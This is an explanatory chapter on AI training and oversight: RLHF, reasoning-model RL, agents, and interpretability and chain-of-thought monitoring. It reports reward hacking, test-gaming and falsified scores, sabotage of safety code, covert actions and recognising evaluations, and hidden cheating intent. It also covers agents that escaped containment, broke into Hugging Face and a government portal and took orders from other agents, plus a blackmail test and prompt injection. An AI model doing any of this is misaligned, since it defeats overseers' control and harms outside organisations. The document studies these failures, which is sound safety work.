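For many tasks nobody can write the reward function at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, mention scrambling an egg, which is easy to recognise and hard to specify. Their solution was to show people two video clips of a program's behaviour, each a second or two long, ask which was better, and train a second network to predict the answers. This network, the reward model, gives each clip a score r, and the scores determine the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

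P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two clips have equal scores, people prefer each one 50% of the time. If the scores differ by 1, people prefer the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The program then trains to earn a high score from the reward model, while people compare new clips of its behavior. A simulated robot learned to do backflips this way with about an hour of human time, though the researchers had no obvious way to write a reward for backflips. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training, because otherwise the program exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

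A system trained on people's comparisons of its behavior could also exploit weaknesses in their judgment. In an experiment that OpenAI reported in 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object, because the comparisons measured what looked right to the person watching.

### InstructGPT

Language models had the same need for an aim. GPT-3's training rewarded it for continuing text, so it might answer a question with more questions, as a list on a web page would. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, adapted it to requests in three steps. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked sets of four to nine answers from the resulting models, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, reinforcement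 learning adjusted the language model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability before reinforcement learning began. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and β sets its size. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues also included some ordinary text prediction in the training, to preserve skills that would otherwise have weakened.

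Contractors preferred answers from the smallest of the resulting InstructGPT models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, the InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Pretraining had evidently given GPT-3 abilities that it seldom used as people wanted until it was trained further on a fairly small amount of human judgement.

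Contractors' preferences are still a proxy for what is good. The 1.3-billion-parameter model they favored was slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a single score had to represent the judgments of people who often disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

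### Principles in writing

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that puts some of these preferences in writing. The model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft using a written principle and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human comparisons on questions of harm. OpenAI later published the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave.

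Written principles bring back one advantage of expert systems, since outsiders can read them and object. But MYCIN's inference engine applied each rule exactly as written, whereas the effect of a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" depends on how a model interprets "harmful" and on whether training instils that interpretation. The document records what the developers intended, so only tests of the finished model can show how far they succeeded.

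### The flattering update of April 2025

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising foolish plans and agreeing with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

OpenAI later said that it had changed several things at once, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

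Training a model on thumbs-up ratings repeated the mistake of ranking tweets by likes and replies, since a thumbs-up is also a kind of engagement. The difference was that the model could write the flattering post itself. OpenAI could correct the problem quickly because the flattery was obvious and the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. A smaller increase in flattery might have been mistaken for a successful update.

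### Bad code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were malicious. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, or recommended something dangerous to a bored user. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

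The flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code but answered other questions normally. As in CoinRun, the original training examples fitted more than one lesson. They could teach "write insecure code" or "harm the user without telling him", and the model seems to have partly learned the second.

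Betley and colleagues chose questions to bring out the effect, and even then most answers were normal. Researchers at OpenAI later found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. The experiment is still troubling for developers who fine-tune a model on a narrow task, because testing only the model's coding would have missed most of what changed.

### Goal-maximising machines and language models

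Such results are relevant to an argument the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in 2008, that a capable system with almost any goal would tend to resist being switched off, protect its goal from alteration and acquire resources, because all of these would help it succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his best-known example, a machine built to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. The machine does exactly what its goal specifies, but the goal leaves out almost everything else its designers cared about.

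In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asked whether GPT-4 had made that fear less plausible. He was mainly addressing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose writers had long warned that human values were too complex to specify. In 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI had compared the problem to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron but leaves out everything else he wants, and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI.

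Unlike the broom, GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and it could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett argued that developers would soon be able to consult such a model as a "human value function", and that MIRI's writers should therefore consider the whole problem easier than they had thought. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

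MIRI's writers replied that he had misidentified the difficulty. According to Soares, whom Barnett quotes, people had always expected an AI to be able to work out what humans valued by reading about them, but "the hard bit is in making it care". Similarly, people know that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

Barnett has the better case about what MIRI used to believe. In the 2017 research agenda he quotes, MIRI used the contraceptive example to argue that a system must be built to pursue the intended goals as well as understand them. But MIRI also called writing out those intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible", and suggested that the machine learn them from data instead, as programs had learned to recognise cats. Developers have since done roughly that with pretraining and human feedback. Rob Bensinger of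 MIRI granted that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

How much this helps depends on how developers use the value function. Consulting it is safer than having another system maximise it, because its scores may match people's judgments of ordinary outcomes and still be high for some bizarre outcome that the other system finds by searching for high scores. OpenAI warned in its 2016 report on CoastRunners that a learned reward could have "unnatural" regions of high reward, like the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. InstructGPT's drift penalty guards against the same problem.

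Developers also have to want to use the better aim. Epstein and colleagues used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, so a platform could presumably do the same, at least roughly, and rank posts by its users' stated values. X's algorithm still mainly predicted engagement, which is closer to what earns the company money.

Later evidence mostly supports the view of MIRI's writers that the remaining difficulty lies in what a model does with its knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it write more often as if enslaving people were right, presumably without making it forget that this is wrong. Reasoning models have also cheated on programming tasks in ways that they could identify, when asked, as contrary to the user's wishes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans on similar lines.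 They define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, with "knowingly" broad enough to include a learned bias. They expect ordinary testing to deal with most honest mistakes, and they concentrate on misalignment and misuse.

This evidence does not show that the difficulty is as great as MIRI's writers believe. Betley and colleagues produced their malicious model by training it on bad examples, and a modest amount of good training largely repaired it. The flattery in ChatGPT came from an identifiable change to the reward. In everyday use, language models have looked much less like paperclip machines than one would expect from the older arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares, who restated their case in a 2025 book, find this only weakly reassuring, because a system with other aims could also behave well as long as doing so satisfied its trainers.

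The disagreement is hardest to settle when people cannot judge the answers. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that hold up when people check them. If people find a false answer more persuasive than the true one, they will prefer it, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and further training will make it more common.

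## Reasoning models and agents: from giving answers to taking actions

A program can check some answers without a human judge. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code to see whether it passes a set of tests. Since 2024, developers have trained language models on large numbers of such problems. Flattery does not help a model pass these checks, but the model can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

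### Training on answers that a program can check

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes a chain of thought, intermediate text in which it can correct mistakes and try different approaches. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

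OpenAI kept the details of its training secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. DeepSeek's model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program rewarded each one, for example with 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training then calculated how each answer compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

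Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. One version of the model, R1-Zero, learned this way without any worked examples, and its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Nobody taught it to check its work, but its chains of thought grew longer during training, presumably because answers that included some checking were right more often.

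If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. But if the problem is impossible and only one of the 16 answers earns the reward, by tampering with the checker, that answer's advantage is 3.87, more than twice that of a right answer in the first example. Training can therefore reinforce successful cheating on an impossible problem more strongly than it reinforces a correct answer to a solvable one.

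### The agent loop

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools:

1. The model reads the user's goal and a record of everything so far.
2. It writes its next step, which may be a request to use a tool, such as "run the tests".
3. Ordinary software carries out the request.
4. The software adds the result to the record, and the loop starts again.

The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished or the software reaches a limit. An agent repairing a program might run the tests, read an error message, change a file and run the tests again, repeating this cycle hundreds of times. Only the third step of the loop affects anything outside the model, so engineers can limit damage at that step by restricting the tools or requiring a person's approval.

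MYCIN also worked in a loop of questions and answers, but it could only advise. A physician wrote the prescription and could ignore bad advice, such as the tetracycline for cholera. An agent with permission to order drugs could place the order before anyone read its reasoning.

MYCIN also kept its instructions apart from its data, because anything the doctor typed could only fill in a fact about the patient. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. It is trained to give them different weight, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat a sentence on the page as information rather than an order. Someone who controls the page can therefore redirect the model by putting instructions in the text, an attack called prompt injection. In a chatbot this leads to a bad answer, but an agent may carry out the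 attacker's instructions with all the permissions its user has given it.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has an even chance of completing. The agent itself may take much more or less time than a person.

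METR estimated the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so its results can't establish how much further the newest models have gone. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much office work lacks. The estimates are rough as well, and METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range from under 2 hours to more than 20.

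That model's results allow a check on a tempting assumption, which is that an agent fails at a constant rate, like a machine with a fixed chance of breaking down each minute. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t would then be

2^(−t/h)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, its chance of success is 80% on tasks of length t = h × log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or 0.32h, where h is its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would then be 32% of 289 minutes, or about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, about 9% of 289. At a constant rate, the model would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, but its measured failure rate was 20%.

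This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for a model. It can do some nearly every time and others almost never, and the time a task takes a human only partly predicts which. A manager who reads that an agent has a five-hour horizon might reasonably stop checking its half-hour tasks, and would then miss the failure of one task in every five. If the failure rate were constant, the agent could do tasks of about four minutes with 99% reliability. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through the two measured points, puts the limit at about seven seconds. The seven-second figure is an extrapolation and could be far off, but it shows how little one can infer from a 50% horizon about work that must almost never go wrong.

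Checking an agent at fixed intervals is therefore a poor rule. Supervisors need to know which kinds of task it fails at, and to check before any step they could not undo. The horizon does not help them identify those steps, because a run that stops without doing damage and a run that deletes the user's files count as the same failure.

### Cheating on the test

Reasoning models soon found ways to earn rewards without doing the work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its cheating matched what the user wanted, o3 answered no all ten times.

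In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to misbehave in ways that its training had never rewarded. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were open to cheating. When they had the model work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Further training with human feedback improved its behaviour in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

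Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model kept cheating. Betley and colleagues had seen the same pattern when users requested insecure code for a security class. These results suggest that a model learns both the act and something about the kind of assistant that would do it. The Anthropic researchers deliberately supplied the documents and chose the vulnerable tasks, so their experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

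Testing for such behaviour is harder if a model can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding information from a user. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their chains of thought that they might be under evaluation. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the chains of thought, and rarer when the researchers added them. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the models recognising the test, and the rate in ordinary use may be higher than 0.4%.

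### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its customers' versions to measure the agents' full ability. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

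The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, a safety research group, and they spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No person had told the agents to do this, and their instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task.

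OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to take part. In July OpenAI had described the same persistence in a new long-running model, which often kept looking for a way around barriers that would have stopped earlier models.

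Training had probably encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer system had increased during one run, and that some had earned a reward. OpenAI has not published its reward formula, but when a problem has no legitimate solution, only cheating can earn a reward, so a few successful cheats could have had a large effect. OpenAI also thinks that agents trained to work in teams had carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

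OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that their main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the required answers, but they went on as if the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI's account also describes this mistake, and the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

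The agents also took instructions from one another. One paused, writing that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection, except that the outside text came from another copy of a model, not a human attacker. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

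This behaviour reached another company because containment and supervision failed. The agents used previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI relied on to isolate them. OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that people had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to the same activity, but they advised that the test did not need to stop.

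The attack faded when many of the agents' runs ended. Fortune (2026) reports that METR and Redwood could not find out why the runs ended, but thought OpenAI had probably stopped the tests without realising what the agents were doing.

OpenAI set a narrow scope for the independent investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had so many records to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. In September, Fortune (2026) described an earlier episode that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose, in which agents had used a German wiki as a message board. METR has called for independent investigators to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, a process that could take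 weeks or months.

### The misconfigured tests at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in six runs altogether. Each model's task was to find hidden information on a fictional company's network. The instructions described the network as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access open.

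| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company's systems and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
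| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The models did harm here partly because they mistook real systems for a test, whereas Apollo and OpenAI had worried about models behaving well because they recognise a test. Mythos 5 even treated the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were staged.

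Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That fairly describes how they began, since the instructions were false and no model had to break out. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because correcting the false belief did not stop the attack. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, regardless of what environment it believed it was in. The newest model behaved best, but three uncontrolled cases with different targets are too few to show a trend.

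Testers sometimes leave an internet connection open deliberately. In August OpenAI disclosed further incidents in tests run by outside organisations. In one of these tests, the UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access so that agents could look for their own tools, as a real attacker would.

### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June while researching public spending on medicines. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent asked for data and was refused. It then got into an old portal belonging to Services Australia, the social services agency, and copied internal files and unpublished statistics about Medicare, the public health system. The government believes the agent did not reach any personal data.

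The task did not involve simulating an attack, and the agent had already been refused, so a badly described test cannot explain what it did. The task was also much closer to ordinary office work than ExploitGym was.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, about two months later, while reviewing the activity of models in training. It did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a general address for reporting security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays by the government too. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the intrusion should not have happened. He said that OpenAI now watched its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

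### The pauses in training

Both companies stopped some of their work after these discoveries. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards.

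That did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a human configuration error to gain limited internet access that nobody had offered it. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after setting teams of agents to attack its own defences, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some of the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used and reported that it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

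Training now runs without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That month, METR and Redwood published the results of a separate trial review, in which they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs.

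## Attempts to make AI systems inspectable again

When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN printed the rule it was applying, using a record it kept during the consultation. Investigators of the agents that broke into Hugging Face could read what the agents had written and done, but they had no such record of the computations behind it. Researchers have tried to recover something like MYCIN's record by decoding a network's internal activity, by reading the reasoning it writes, and by returning part of the work to rules and proofs.

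### From activations to a graph

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. One number alone usually means little, because networks seem to store more concepts than they have units, so each unit takes part in many concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list. They write the activations x as a sum:

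x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each c measures how active that feature is. A second network, often a sparse autoencoder, learns the features from a very large number of activations. It has to reconstruct x accurately using only a few features at a time. One public example has 32,768 features and uses 16 for each token. A researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, choosing "Texas", for example, if they all concern Texas.

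In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such features through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement network with 30 million features to imitate part of the model, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. They presented the results as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", arrows ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

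Because the graph describes the replacement network, the researchers then tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento".

### Two accounts of one sum

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. A parallel path handled only the last digits, using what was in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95.

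When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Their graph showed the same parallel paths as before and no carrying. They suggest the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text.

MYCIN's explanations cited rules it had applied, so deleting one of those rules could have changed the result. The language model correctly described how to add, but its description would not help anyone predict which sums the model gets wrong.

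In a medical example, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model's answer was visual disturbances. In the graph, the features for pregnancy and blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt had not named, and these activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile disorders that had also appeared in the graph.

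This chain looks much like one of MYCIN's, but MYCIN could print a trace in any consultation, while Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they examined. Even in those cases, the graph covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and people chose the labels and decided which features to group together.

### What a graph can miss

An attribution graph can also be wrong about the features it includes. Suppose a sparse autoencoder keeps the two features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Three features score 5, 3 and 2.9, so the third is off. A researcher then removes a feature in an earlier layer, which lowers the second score to 2.8, so the third feature turns on and the second turns off. A standard graph keeps the same two features on, so it predicts only a small drop in the second and no change in the third.

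In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested five pairs of public autoencoders and found that removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. On one pair, the typical error in the predicted change was 74% of the size of the true change. Selecting the features again after the removal cut the error to 12%.

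However, on a test of subject-verb agreement, the corrected graph predicted changes in the model's output less accurately than the standard one. Li used models with at most 160 million parameters, and Lindsey and colleagues used a different kind of replacement network, so these percentages do not apply directly to the graphs of Claude.

Some researchers have instead trained networks that should be easier to read from the start, by forcing most of the weights to be zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this produced small circuits that people could understand, but acknowledges that the circuits are not fully faithful by a strict standard called causal scrubbing. This test replaces internal activity with other activity that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the model still behaves the same way.

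### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. It links a model's internal activity to words that the model might write later. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers calculate how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the final layer, at the current token and all later ones. They average the results over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J, for that layer. For any activations h, they then calculate

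word scores = W × norm(J × h)

W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, and "norm" adjusts the scale of those activations. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. The highest-scoring words are those the activity would tend to make the model write in general, even if it doesn't write them this time.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the readout of Claude's internal activity, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Such patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

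The lens is useful in safety testing. When asked to improve a system's performance score, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote false numbers into the file that held the score, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it did so. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so, but the readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This fits the earlier evidence from OpenAI and Apollo that a model's good behaviour in a test can depend partly on recognising the test.

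*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments that Anthropic invited from outside experts. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind, reports that he and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They confirmed the core claims but could not replicate the results for poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thought this might be because his team had made errors or because the model was weaker. On questions that needed two facts in sequence, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so those results did not show that the model had used the intermediate step.

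Nanda was also less sure about the blackmail result. Suppressing a pattern linked to "fake" may make the model less likely to write that word, which alone could change what it writes next. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, and would use it to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, not to confirm them. The lens finds the variables in a computation but not the procedure that connects them. In the sum above, it might show that a model had reached 95 but not the two paths that led there.

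### How often models mention a hint

A chain of thought is much easier to read than activations because it is already in words, but words can misdescribe a computation, as the model's account of carrying the 1 did. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a mathematics example in which Claude settled on the final number first and then found steps that led to it, which a reader would have taken for the calculation.

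Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

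Researchers also trained models on tasks where a planted flaw let them earn the reward without solving the problem. The models learned to use the flaw on more than 99% of the tasks, but in most of these experiments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A monitor that relied on the models to describe their cheating would have missed nearly all of it in those experiments.

These tasks were an unfavourable test, because a model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down. On a long task, it may need the chain of thought to keep track of intermediate results. In another 2025 study, OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it could read only the actions and final output. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that on tasks too hard to do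 without written reasoning, models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor unless they had substantial help.

The OpenAI study also showed how developers could lose this advantage. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it cheated less at first. With further training, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so. A developer who trains a model until its chain of thought looks harmless may therefore leave its behaviour unchanged.

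### A fragile opportunity

In July 2025, more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called the ability to monitor models' written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity. Monitoring is possible because today's models learned to reason from human language and need written steps for hard problems. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary language, since training rewards the answer whether or not a person can follow the reasoning. New designs might also reason in activations alone, without writing any steps. The researchers asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

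In the commentary collected by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda gives another reason to expect a decline. A model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token, so it writes down intermediate results to continue. Larger models can perform more steps before they write anything, and the steps that matter most for monitoring might no longer appear in the text. For that reason, he regards methods such as the Jacobian lens as a backup.

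In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Monitors that read chains of thought can still be useful, but estimates based on older models may overstate how much they catch in this one.

### Expert systems drafted by a language model

People can also write important behaviour as readable rules. Collecting knowledge from specialists was a large part of the work of building an expert system, and a language model can now do much of it.

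In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) had language models write facts in Prolog, a logic programming language. Their program asks a model for concepts related to a topic such as Plato, then for concepts related to each of those, and stores the answers as statements that an inference engine can use. They checked 250 facts each from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 against reference works and found that 99.2% and 99.6% were correct, respectively.

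The topics were famous writers, philosophers and historical events, which encyclopedias cover thoroughly. MYCIN's rules recorded specialists' judgements about uncertain evidence, which are harder to look up. Checking facts automatically was also difficult. A program that compared 76 of them with Wikidata, a public database, confirmed only 36, mostly because it matched names to the wrong entries, such as *Hamlet* to the 1948 film. After correcting for such mismatches, Garrido-Merchán and Puente put the accuracy at 96.8%.

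Generating facts automatically shifts the work from writing them to checking them. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that about 25,000 facts take an hour to generate and cost $10.50. If 0.8% are wrong, the collection contains about 200 errors. A specialist who spent one minute on each fact would need more than ten working weeks to find them. The specialist would then have a large knowledge base to maintain, the burden that wore down XCON's engineers.

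### Letting a model revise a safety rule

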